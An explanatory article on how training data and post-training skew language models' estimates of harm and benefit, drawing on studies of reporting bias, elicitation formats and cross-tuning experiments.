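# How training data skews language models' judgements of harm and benefit

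## What a language model does when it judges harm or benefit

A language model is a computer program that calculates how likely each possible next word is, given the words before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. People ask them how much damage a policy would do, whether a post breaks a rule, or which of two dangers should get funding first. Their answers can lean consistently in one direction. This lean may come partly from the text the model learned from, partly from later training, and partly from the wording of the question.

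Companies already act on automated judgements of this kind. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported from internal documents that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, in which staff asked whether a new feature might violate privacy or harm minors. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" from an AI system. Meta replied that it automates only low-risk decisions, and it neither confirmed nor denied the details to Fortune (2025). It also wrote that language models had begun to outperform people in some areas of content moderation. In medicine, *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical case of a model that advises letting a scheduled operation go ahead, but advises against arranging the same operation for the same patient if it isn't already scheduled. A bank that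 asks a model how badly a default would hurt a borrower faces a similar problem.

### From text to an answer

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer feeds the model a huge body of text, split into tokens (words or parts of words), and adjusts the model's internal numbers to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. This procedure does not reward truth or fairness as such. Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, illustrates this with the word "nurse". Working in healthcare is part of the word's meaning, while the frequent use of "she" in sentences about nurses reflects how a society divides its jobs. The model learns both facts from word frequencies, and training on prediction alone provides no way to distinguish them.

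Models also learn connections that few texts make directly. In Resnik's example, *Les Misérables* and the battle of Thermopylae rarely appear together, but both often appear near "outnumbered", which is enough for a model to link them. Similarly, a model could associate a technology with danger because writers discuss it in the vocabulary they use for disasters, even if hardly anyone claims that it kills. Writers also do not mention events in proportion to how often they happen, which researchers call reporting bias.

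At this point the model is a base model, which continues text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, notes that a base model indiscriminately reproduces the patterns in its training data, including misinformation and toxicity. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it on instructions paired with good answers (instruction tuning). Then they have people compare several outputs and pick the better ones. In the classic procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns to predict those choices, and developers adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. A newer method, direct preference optimization, trains the language model on the preferred and rejected answers without a reward model.

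Pretraining uses far more data than post-training. Olmo 3 is a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI has published the models' complete data and intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the family's post-training at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of that. Between the two stages came "midtraining" on another 100 billion tokens, into which the developers deliberately mixed instruction data and worked-out reasoning. Even a base model may therefore have seen more than ordinary human text.

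Researchers disagree about how far post-training can correct the skews a model acquires in pretraining. Resnik is pessimistic, for two main reasons. Developers normally penalise the model for moving too far from its pretrained state, to stop it drifting into gibberish that the reward model scores highly, and the penalty protects unwanted associations along with useful ones. Human feedback also replaces the leanings of a vast number of writers with those of a much smaller group of raters. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, also describes the raters as unrepresentative and adds that the data is almost entirely English. But Resnik cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues that seems to count against this pessimism. They trained models to write malicious computer code, and the models then gave harmful advice about marriage. If such narrow later training can shift answers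 in unrelated areas, post-training can change a model more than superficially, and it can introduce a skew of its own.

Resnik's essay is an argument from principle, mostly about stereotypes, and contains no measurements of how models estimate harm. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) had already traced discriminatory and toxic output "in large part" to the choice of training text. Both works give good reason to expect that models inherit distortions, but showing that a particular distortion came from pretraining takes more evidence, such as finding the same distortion in both the training text and the base model.

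When a language model is asked to rate how harmful a dam failure is from 0 to 10, it computes a probability for each possible continuation and outputs one, perhaps "9". Many current models write out some reasoning first, which can help, but they generate that reasoning by the same process. Unless the model looks up or works out casualty figures along the way, its rating need not depend on them.

### The parts of a harm estimate

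A judgement such as "this would be very harmful" compresses several quantities into one. The European Union's AI Act, in the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, takes risk to be the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) divides severity further, into scale (how grave the effect is), scope (how many people it reaches) and reversibility. It also asks assessors to consider whether some of those people are especially vulnerable. For a simple estimate these elements reduce to a product:

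*harm = probability × number affected × severity × weight*

Severity here is measured per person and includes how long the effect lasts. The weight is how much each affected person counts, and in most calculations it is implicitly 1 for everyone.

Suppose that over the next ten years a town can afford to deal with either a possible leak from a chemical plant or fumes from a busy road, but not both.

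| | Chemical leak | Traffic fumes |
|---|---|---|
| Probability over ten years | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| People affected if it happens | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Severity per person (0 = none, 1 = as bad as death) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Weight per person | 1 | 1 |
| Expected harm | 60 | 90 |

The fumes are a 50% larger problem than the leak. But if a model puts the probability of a leak at 3% instead of 1%, an error few readers would consider serious, and gets everything else right, the leak comes out at 180. That is twice the figure for the fumes, so the town spends its money on the wrong problem.

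Because the parts multiply, an error of a factor of *k* in any one of them multiplies the whole estimate by *k*. The ranking flips once *k* exceeds the true ratio between the two harms, here 90/60 = 1.5. Tripling the number of people downwind, or the severity of their injuries, would have had the same effect as tripling the probability, and so would two errors of about 1.7 each in the same direction. An error common to both items is less damaging. A model that triples both severities, to 0.9 and 0.3, estimates 180 for the leak and 270 for the fumes. The order is still right, but the figures will mislead anyone who compares the harm with the cost of preventing it.

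Taking the product means assuming that a harm to 20,000 people is exactly twenty times as bad as the same harm to 1,000, and that a 1% chance of disaster is one hundredth as bad as the disaster. Someone who thinks a catastrophe wrecks a community in ways that scattered illness does not may reject both assumptions without being wrong about any number in the table.

### Error, disagreement and artefact

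If the model answers only that the leak is worse, the town cannot tell why. The model may have the facts wrong. It may instead give extra weight to people near the plant, say because they are poor and had no say in where it was built. Or it may have picked the leak because the question listed it first.

Factual errors about the magnitude of a harm or benefit can be checked against outside evidence. For example, records from comparable plants can help check the estimated probability of harm, and a census can help check the number of people affected. For rare or unrepeatable events, the check is weaker and slower because it requires scoring many forecasts against what later happened.

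Differences of value have no such answer key, though they can easily look like factual differences in a model's output. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports experiments that gave a range of models forced choices between two items. Some items were factual, such as populations and half-lives, and others came from the Moral Machine, a collection of dilemmas in which a self-driving car must sacrifice somebody. Both kinds of item produce a list of pairwise choices, but we can look up the right order only for the factual ones. A choice about whom to sacrifice can still be checked against a stated norm, such as a rule that all lives count equally, or against the surveyed views of a named population. This check shows whether the choice agrees with that norm or population, but does not establish that either is correct.

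Severity is partly a matter of fact, such as how long a burn takes to heal, and partly a value judgement, such as how bad the burn is compared with death. However, health researchers have measured what people think about such comparisons and published the results as disability weights.

The standard for identifying an artefact of the question is the model's own answer to an equivalent question. Lee and colleagues built pairs of scenarios to test this. In one pair, a friend can put a badly injured deer out of its misery. The first version asks whether to tell the friend, who is waiting for an instruction, to go ahead. The second asks whether to intervene when the friend is about to act. Answering "no" leaves the deer alive and suffering in the first version but lets it die in the second. A model that answers "yes" and then "no" therefore favours euthanasia both times, and one that answers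 "no" and then "yes" opposes it both times. A person might share or dispute either stance. A model that answers "no" twice shows a tendency towards doing nothing rather than a view about the deer.

Across 218 such pairs, Lee and colleagues found this double "no" in 55% of cases for Google's Gemma-3-12B and in 6% for Gemini-2.0-Flash. In another 23% of cases, the Gemini model recommended acting both times, which is just as inconsistent. The double "no" rates are also high because the benchmark keeps only scenarios on which simulated adherents of different moral theories disagreed. On a random sample from the full pool, the average rate fell from about 30% to about 17%. The eight models are mostly small or no longer recent, so the percentages are weak evidence about the strongest current systems, although the same pairing method can be used to test them.

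### Ways of asking

An elicitation format is the way someone asks for a judgement. The main formats are a quantity with units (how many deaths), a rating on a fixed scale, a yes or no, and a choice between two options. An evaluator can present each item in its own prompt (single evaluation) or several side by side (joint evaluation). Only a quantity with units can be compared directly with a record, whereas a rating such as "7 out of 10" has no meaning until something defines what a 7 is.

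Yes-or-no questions can be an unreliable test of a model's judgement. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) notes that a single "yes" combines a verdict, a word and a position among the options. He varied the three independently, putting twenty moral dilemmas to ten frontier models in about 1.35 million trials. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning switched off, showed the largest distortion, −0.91 on a scale where 1 is the greatest possible bias. Nearly all of it came from a tendency to choose the word "no" and whichever option came last, with almost no sign of a preference for rejecting the proposal. Ratings were more stable, varying by 0.10 to 0.21 on the same scale when Huang reworded and rescaled the questions in equivalent ways. Free-text decisions that a second model classified also agreed well with the ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87.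 Huang tested only moral dilemmas, and a format that is stable for those may be less stable for estimates of magnitude.

*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) separates a model's pattern of judgements across stories from its answering habits, such as a preference for "no" or for the second option. The pattern largely survived translation. In 39 of 48 cases, it was distinctive enough to identify the same model in another language. The answering habits varied by model and by language. If a model says yes more often in German than in Japanese, the difference could therefore come from these habits rather than from its moral judgements.

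Forced choice also hides the absence of a firm preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare abstract values such as privacy and truthfulness, and allowed "equal" and "depends" as answers. The models used those two options in 48% to 100% of comparisons. Without them, all of these comparisons would have been turned into a ranking. The extra options also changed how well the abstract rankings matched the models' forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 once the options had filtered out weak comparisons. When the dilemmas offered the neutral options too, the correlation for many models fell to zero or below, partly because Mahajan and colleagues discarded neutral answers and few others remained.

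### When "bias" is the right word

Definitions of bias vary. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, start from the philosophers Danks and London's definition, "deviation from a standard", and object that it is too broad, because it would count an athlete who misses the qualifying mark as biased. They find Kelly's account more useful, in which bias in the critical sense is a systematic departure from a genuine norm. *Pseudo AI Bias* (2022), a survey of definitions across the sciences, likewise requires the error to be systematic and to favour one side. One wild guess about the chemical plant is therefore only an error, and guesses that scatter evenly around the truth are noise. Estimates for industrial accidents that are consistently three times too high are biased. A more exact name for this is "judgement skew", meaning a systematic gap, in a known direction, between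 a model's judgements and a stated standard.

Resnik offers a formal definition that needs no outside standard. If *P(o)* is the distribution of a model's outputs before it sees a particular input and *P(o|a)* the distribution after it sees input *a*, bias is

*B = 1 / D( P(o|a) ‖ P(o) )*

where *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are. A model that rates every event 7, whatever the event, has *D* = 0 and infinite bias. This captures stubbornness well. It misses the failure in the town's case, since a model could respond sharply to every input and still put the probability of a leak three times too high. Resnik himself treats bias in this sense as value-free, and holds that calling a bias harmful always brings in a norm.

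A claim that a model is biased has to name the norm it relies on, because the same output can satisfy one norm and violate another. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) repeats Danks and London's distinction between statistical, legal and moral bias, and notes that statistically sound data can still lead to decisions that are legally or morally biased. Suppose a model's severity ratings exactly reproduce past court awards for injury. The ratings are unbiased relative to the awards, but if the courts gave women less than men for the same injury, the ratings violate a standard of equal treatment. Unequal treatment can also be what the user wants, as when a health agency deliberately gives more weight to children. Waters and Honenberger advise anyone who alleges bias to say which standard the system violates and why the violation is bad in that setting.

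Without such a standard, "biased" tends to mean only that the speaker disagrees. A model that favours euthanasia for the deer in both versions of the question has made no factual mistake, and the framing has not changed its answer. A reader who would spare the animal disagrees with the model about values. Calling the model biased would begin to make sense if its developer had promised neutrality on euthanasia and the model then favoured the same side in case after case.

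## What text over-reports, and whether models correct for it

Reporting bias is the mismatch between how common things are and how often text mentions them. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) described it as a problem for programs that collect general knowledge from text, which usually treat a claim as more likely to be true the more often it appears. One such program, Knext, extracted nearly a million instances of the claim that people can have eyes, but fewer than 1,600 of the claim that they can have spleens.

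Gordon and Van Durme illustrated the bias with counts from about a trillion words of web text, gathered around 2006. "Murdered" appears 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" is about 15 times as common as "was on time". Their figures on travel are the most relevant to judging danger. The first two columns below are theirs, and the third divides the mentions by the number of crashes in the United States in 2006.

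| | Miles travelled per crash | Mentions of a crash or accident | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 390,000 | 1,750,000 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 120,000 | 270,000 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 80,000,000 | 600,000 | 7,300 |

Per mile, motorcycles crash about 650 times as often as planes, yet writers mention plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. The last column is only a rough guide, because web pages also discuss crashes in other years and countries.

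Gordon and Van Durme give two main reasons for reporting bias. People leave out what their readers already know, a habit that the philosopher Paul Grice described as a rule of conversation, and they write about what interests them. Writers rarely mention that a man has two legs, but may well mention that he has one. Rarity alone is not enough, since a scratch on the left arm is unusual and still goes unmentioned. People may also report important facts that are unsurprising. A report on a Californian forest fire will give the number of homes destroyed and people killed, but will probably leave out the chipmunks killed. If some kinds of victim rarely appear in print, reporting bias can therefore distort the number of victims in a harm estimate as well as the probability of harm.

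The bias also varies by genre. Sports pages over-report matches, and an encyclopaedia covers different events from a novel. A training corpus mixes many genres, so measuring the bias in one genre shows what that genre contributes but not the overall bias of the corpus.

### Deaths in the news

Causes of death are a good subject for measuring reporting bias because health agencies count the deaths. *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (Our World in Data, 2025) compared deaths in the United States in 2023 with coverage in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Fox News website. It covered the twelve leading causes of death plus homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism, which together accounted for 76% of American deaths that year. For each outlet, it counted the articles that mentioned each cause and calculated that cause's share of the total.

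Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths on the list but received 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism together received more than half. In the New York Times, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was over 18,000 times. Results were similar for the other two outlets, despite their different politics.

The terrorism ratio is so high partly because terrorism killed only 16 people in the United States that year. With 160 deaths and the same coverage, the ratio would have been about 1,800. The article count may also include coverage of attacks abroad, while the death count covers only the United States. An article that mentions terrorism may be about a court case or an airport rule and give no impression of how often terrorism kills people. Three days after publication, Our World in Data corrected an error that had counted drug overdoses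 twice, but this changed the results only slightly.

Our World in Data explains the pattern much as Gordon and Van Durme do. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so a headline about it would be the same every morning, whereas each murder or plane crash is a new story. Outlets also depend on readers, who choose the dramatic stories.

Three news outlets are a very small part of a language model's pretraining corpus, which also contains textbooks, forums, medical papers and computer code. The figure of 18,000 therefore does not describe the corpus as a whole. A model tuned on news would be more exposed to this skew than a general-purpose model.

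Text can over-report good events too. In Gordon and Van Durme's web data, "won the race" appears more than six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners. "Won the Academy Award" is more than three times as common as "nominated for the Academy Award". People write about victories, as they do about murders, because readers want to know about them. Announcements of breakthroughs could therefore make one technology look better than it is, while reports of accidents could make another look worse. Evidence from a few phrases and three news outlets is not enough to establish whether a whole corpus over-reports good events more than bad ones.

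### Colour as a test case

The colours of ordinary objects offer a simple test of whether models inherit reporting bias, since people largely agree on these colours but seldom write them down. In the Google Books collection, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana", because writers have little reason to mention that a banana is yellow.

Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked crowdworkers how often 521 common objects appear in each of eleven colours. They then had 14 text-only models complete sentences such as "Most bananas are ...". The models were versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which are tiny by current standards. On average, the models' answers correlated at about 0.63 with how often books pair each object with each colour, but only at about 0.4 with the crowdworkers' ratings. For objects with one or a few typical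 colours, the models amplified the text's bias by 5% to 6% on average, so their answers were slightly further from people's ratings than the raw word counts were. Paik and colleagues concluded that training on text alone inherently limits what a model can understand.

This matched earlier work on events. In 2020, Shwartz and Choi repeated, on small pretrained models, the comparisons Gordon and Van Durme had made, and found that the models overestimated rare events and actions.

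A year later, much larger models produced a different result. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested several families of models on the same 521 objects, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. The largest GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the largest PaLM had 540 billion, while the earlier models had at most 1.5 billion. For objects with a single typical colour, always choosing the colour that appears most often beside the object's name in books gives the right answer 44% of the time. The best of the small models did no better. With five worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 scored 82% and the largest PaLM 81%.

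Comparing models within one family is more informative because they usually share training data. As PaLM grew from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters, the correlation between its answers and people's ratings rose from 0.53 to 0.66. Its correlation with the book counts fell only slightly, from 0.62 to 0.60, so the larger model only partly overcame the bias.

Removing the worked examples from the prompt lowered the largest PaLM's score on single-colour objects from 81% to 53%. Some of the apparent inherited skew therefore came from failing to draw out what the model had already learned.

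Liu and colleagues note that they counted only two- and three-word phrases, so a model might have learned a banana's colour from a longer passage. They add that it might also have learned how "most" is used, since writers are unlikely to use "most" with an unusual colour. They searched books rather than the models' training data, but they doubt that this difference could explain scores above 80%.

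### Likely and unlikely events

Estimating harm requires knowing which events are common, and the evidence on events is less encouraging than the evidence on colour. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested models on pairs of sentences that differ only in who does what to whom. Some pairs contrast a possible event with an impossible one ("The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher"), and others contrast a likely event with an unlikely one ("The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny"). A model passed if it gave the more plausible sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

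The five models were all base models. They ranged from BERT, released in 2018, to MPT, a 30-billion-parameter model added in a later revision of the paper.

| | Models, average | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Possible against impossible | 96% | 100% |
| Likely against unlikely | 78% | 95% |

Only two of the five models gave a higher probability to a principal scolding a child than to a child scolding a principal, and only one gave a higher probability to a craftsman teaching a trainee than to the reverse. Larger models did better, and MPT reached 84% on the pairs of likely and unlikely events.

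The impossible events mostly involved objects acting on people, so Kauf and colleagues checked whether the kind of sentence alone explained the gap. In a second set of sentences, a person acted on an object in both versions, as in "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The models averaged 89% on these, still clearly below their score on impossible events.

For harm, the pairs of likely and unlikely events matter more. A chemical leak and a traffic accident are both possible, and a town's planners need to know how much more common one is than the other. Reporting bias would make this comparison difficult, because people often choose to write about unlikely events. Kauf and colleagues mention this bias as an obstacle to learning about events from text, but their experiment does not isolate it from other causes of error.

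The study measured the probability of sentences, which depends on how likely someone is to write them, including how common their words are. When words were replaced with near-synonyms, such as "instructor" for "teacher", the correlation between the old and new scores was between 0.27 and 0.56, depending on the model, compared with 0.90 for human ratings. A model can give a low probability to a sentence about a common event and still answer correctly when asked how common the event is.

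### Why a model can do better than a word count

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, and the right prediction depends on the preceding words. A model that continues a crime story should copy the reporting bias of crime stories and mention murder more often than breathing. After "The leading cause of death in the United States is", most writers continue with "heart disease", so a model that predicts well has to do the same. Training on both kinds of text lets a model write a typical crime story and also report mortality figures accurately.

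Besides mentions, a corpus contains mortality tables, epidemiology papers, safety statistics and articles criticizing the gap between news coverage and actual risk, such as Our World in Data's.

Elazar, Mahabal and colleagues (2019), in *How Large Are Lions?*, showed how much numerical information a simple method can extract from the web. Their program searched billions of English pages for measurements with units, such as "50 miles per hour", and collected the values that appeared near each noun, verb and adjective. Comparing the middle values for two physical objects correctly identified the larger one in 88% of questions. In a separate check, human raters agreed 69% of the time that the typical value was in the right range, to within about an order of magnitude.

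Elazar and colleagues describe their collection as "quite resilient" to reporting bias, because it uses the numbers writers give for a lion's size, regardless of how often lions are mentioned. Some values were still exaggerated, because people quote temperatures when the weather is extreme. The program's average temperature for Libya, for example, was an absurd 57.7°C. Numbers in text can therefore be skewed too, particularly where writers measure only exceptional cases.

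Text also contains indirect evidence about ordinary events. Gordon and Van Durme give the example "Sally crashed her car into a tree but wasn't hurt", where "but" implies that someone who crashes a car may be hurt. "I hadn't slept in days" similarly implies that people normally sleep every day. The researchers' program could use such clues only where someone had written a rule for them, while a large language model may learn to use them by predicting words. Gordon and Van Durme did not think such clues would remove the problem, since text still refers to "a plane that crashed" much more often than "a plane that landed".

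If models use published statistics to correct for reporting bias, they should correct best for hazards with published figures, such as heart disease and road accidents. They should correct less well for the harms of a new technology, because the training data may contain many alarming or enthusiastic articles about it but no statistics on outcomes. This is an inference from how models learn, and the colour and event studies did not test it.

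### What a partial correction would leave

A simple model of the problem shows how much skew could survive. Suppose that a language model's estimate of the deaths from some cause is a mixture of the truth and the amount of coverage. Let *t* be the true number of deaths and *m* the number that coverage alone would suggest, if deaths were distributed in the same way as articles. Give coverage a weight *w* and the truth the remaining weight, and combine them on a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that differ by factors of thousands:

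*log(estimate) = w × log(m) + (1 − w) × log(t)*

Rearranging gives the factor by which the estimate is wrong:

*estimate / t = (m / t)^w*

Our World in Data measured the ratio *m/t*. It is about 18,000 for terrorism, 43 for homicide and one eighth for heart disease and cancer together. The table shows the resulting errors for several invented values of the weight *w*. Nobody has measured *w* for a real model.

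| Weight on coverage (*w*) | Terrorism | Homicide | Heart disease and cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 7.1 | 2.1 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 130 | 6.6 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 18,000 | 43 | 0.13 |

With a weight of 0.2, the model has mostly corrected for the coverage, but it would still overestimate deaths from terrorism about sevenfold (about 114 instead of 16) and underestimate deaths from heart disease and cancer by a third.

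The order would still be right, because heart disease and cancer killed about 1.3 million of the people in the count, and terrorism would overtake them only if *w* exceeded about 0.95. Someone could use this model to find out whether terrorism or heart disease kills more people, but not to compare the cost of preventing a death from each, because the ratio between the two estimates is wrong by a factor of almost eleven. Homicide's ranking is less certain, because doubling its estimate could move it above causes that kill slightly more people.

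### Biased media and human judgement

People also read the news, and psychologists long assumed that people's estimates of risk follow it. The standard evidence was a 1978 study in which Lichtenstein and colleagues asked Americans to estimate the yearly deaths from 41 causes. They concluded that people overestimate dramatic causes such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimate quiet ones such as diabetes. Newspaper coverage had the same skew, so the researchers suggested that it might explain the errors.

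Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, tested both halves of this claim on the original data and on two later replications, from Germany and Switzerland. He ranked the causes of death by actual deaths, by media coverage and by people's estimates, and scaled each ranking from 0 to 1. He then checked whether dramatic causes ranked higher in media coverage, or in people's estimates, than in actual deaths. He adjusted for how common each cause was, because dramatic causes might also be rarer.

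In the media, dramatic causes of death were over-ranked by 0.26 relative to undramatic ones, and the skew appeared in all three datasets. In people's estimates, the difference was only 0.03 (95% interval −0.03 to 0.09). The well-known tendency to overestimate dramatic causes relative to undramatic ones appeared in the 1978 data but not in the two replications, and the combined data favoured the conclusion that it does not exist. Most of the other datasets Pachur found, which recorded people's estimates but not media coverage, showed no sign of it either.

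People's estimates followed how many cases they could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances. Pachur suggests that people keep track of where a memory comes from and discount examples from the media when judging how common something is.

An opinion survey seems to contradict him. Ipsos' *Why do you think fewer people die from disease*, an undated page, reports that 16,000 people in 32 countries put heart disease at 11% of deaths, when the true figure is 32%. They put transport injuries at 10%, compared with a true figure of 2%.

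The two results are partly compatible. Someone who knows nothing about the 14 causes of death in the Ipsos survey might guess about 7% for each, which is too low for common causes and too high for rare ones, regardless of news coverage. The survey's figures don't fully fit this explanation, because people guessed 5% for neurological disorders, below both 7% and the actual 9%. An expert quoted by Ipsos proposed that people underestimate causes that kill mainly the old. To isolate media influence, a test has to compare dramatic and undramatic causes that are equally common, which Pachur's adjustment approximates.

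His method has weaknesses too. Ranks don't reflect the size of an error, so they would not show the sevenfold overestimate of terrorism in the illustration above, where the order barely changes. He calls his measure conservative for this reason. He also used averages across participants, which can hide individual patterns, and the three main datasets have only 45 to 85 participants each.

Pachur limits his conclusion to estimates of frequency, so the media may still affect how worried people are. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey cited by Our World in Data, 33% of Americans who often followed local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 10% of those who rarely did. Worried people may seek out crime news, so the survey doesn't show that the news caused their concern. But it does suggest that someone can correctly estimate how many people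 a danger kills and still have a skewed sense of how bad it is. A harm rating from 0 to 10 could reflect either the estimate or that skewed sense.

Pachur's results show that people can take in skewed reports without making equally skewed estimates, but they don't establish whether language models can too. A model has no friends or relatives whose deaths it could recall, so it would need another source to correct for the skew in the news. Mortality statistics are the obvious one, and personal writing about illness in blogs and forums may also help.

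### What tests of current models exist

The direct test of whether models correct for over-reporting would be to ask current models how many people die from each of a range of causes and compare the answers with mortality records. A brief search of preprints found no study that does this, though one may well exist elsewhere, and several published tests are similar.

*CogBias* (2026), a benchmark of human-like biases in language models, includes the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge events as more frequent when examples come easily to mind. It states that models may give too much weight to information that is frequent or prominent in their training data, but it cites earlier research for this, and the passage includes no measurements of deaths or hazards. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests availability by asking a model for the probability of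 an outcome with and without a recent example of that outcome in the prompt. This measures how easily the prompt sways the model, and a model could ignore the example but still have learned from the news that terrorism is common.

*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) used questionnaires about attitudes to risk and found that models' answers showed far more concern than people's about dangers to health and morals. This result concerns harm, but it does not show that models misjudge how often harm occurs. Post-training that rewards cautious answers could also produce it, even if the original training text were not skewed.

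The closest parallel to the pattern in the news comes from research on robots. *EMBGuard* (2026) tested whether models that process images and text could recognise when a scene was dangerous for a robot to act in and identify the danger. The models named fire, electrical, slipping and cutting hazards too often, and missed crushing, contamination and chemical exposure. They also raised many false alarms; Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro classed 83% of the harmless scenes as risky. Fire is more vivid than contamination, so this resembles the contrast between homicide and heart disease. But the paper attributes the errors to visual shortcuts, because a flame is visible in a picture and a contaminated surface often is not. It does not compare the errors with how often each hazard appears in the training data.

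## Tracing a skew to pretraining or to later training

Suppose a language model consistently puts the chance of an industrial accident three times too high. The skew could come from the pretraining text, because news outlets over-report accidents. It could also come from post-training, if human raters rewarded cautious answers, or from a web search that had just supplied the model with a page of accident reports. Training is also partly random, so a second run on the same data might have produced a smaller skew. A developer can't tell these explanations apart from the outputs alone, and one who picks the wrong explanation could filter accident reports out of a corpus for months without changing the estimates.

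The most direct test would be to pretrain two models on texts that differ only in, for example, whether most of the accident coverage is included, then give both the same post-training and compare their estimates. Pretraining a large model twice costs too much for most research groups, so they use cheaper designs. Some compare a base model with its chatbot version. Others swap the instruction data of two base models, or continue pretraining an existing model on selected text.

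### Swapping the instruction data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) looked for the origin of language models' cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational choice that psychologists have documented in people. They measured 32 biases, 30 of them from the benchmark in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, which compares a model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to a version containing a possible trigger. For anchoring, the neutral prompt asks what share of the testing equipment to allocate to a new protocol, and the other version first asks whether the share should exceed 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1. A positive score means the trigger shifted the answers in the direction typical of people, a negative score means it shifted them the other way, and a score near 0 means there was no consistent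 shift.

Itzhak and colleagues needed base models whose developers had published both the training data and the instruction-tuning recipe, so they chose OLMo-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Google's T5-11B. OLMo's developers had tuned it on Tulu-2, a curated set of conversations. Google had tuned T5 on Flan, which combines more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format.

Itzhak and colleagues first measured the role of chance by tuning each model three times on its own instruction data, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of any newly added parameters. Many scores barely moved, but some changed a great deal. T5's in-group bias, a preference for members of one's own group, was −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 in the three runs. Scores averaged across the runs correlated moderately with those of the developers'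 own tuned models, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. A bias measured in a single tuned model may therefore be partly due to chance.

Itzhak and colleagues then swapped the datasets, which they call cross-tuning. They tuned OLMo on Flan and T5 on Tulu-2, again with three seeds each. With the earlier runs, this made twelve models, three for each combination of base model and dataset. If biases come from instruction data, models tuned on the same dataset should resemble each other, whereas if biases come from pretraining, the resemblance should be between models built on the same base.

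To compare whole patterns of bias, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in a 32-dimensional space. They then grouped the points by base model or by instruction data and measured how well each grouping fitted. One of their measures, the silhouette score, compares a model's average distance *a* from the other members of its group with its average distance *b* from the members of the other group:

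*s = (b − a) / max(a, b)*

The score is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for groups that overlap. Itzhak and colleagues repeated the analysis with about 6,000 scores per model, one for each scenario instead of one for each bias.

| Grouping | Silhouette, by bias | Silhouette, by scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
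| Found by an algorithm | 0.104 | 0.052 |

The algorithm in the last row, k-means, sorts the models into two compact groups without using information about their training. On the scenario scores, it separated the OLMo models from the T5 models with two exceptions. Itzhak and colleagues concluded that pretraining is the main influence on these biases and that instruction data makes smaller adjustments.

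The base model is clearly the better predictor, but a silhouette of 0.104 is low, so the two groups overlap considerably. With the 32 bias scores, the average distance between groups was 12% larger than within them when the researchers grouped by base model, and 4% larger when they grouped by instruction data.

Individual biases also differ from the overall pattern. The table gives the average score over three seeds for four of them. Belief bias here means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, and negativity bias means giving more weight to negative information.

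| | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Negativity bias | −0.20 | 0.28 | −0.19 | 0.09 |

Belief bias and the framing effect depend almost entirely on the base model. Loss aversion and negativity bias, which are closer to judgements of harm and benefit, change sign depending on the instruction data. Switching the base model changes the average score more than switching the instruction dataset does for 18 of the 32 biases.

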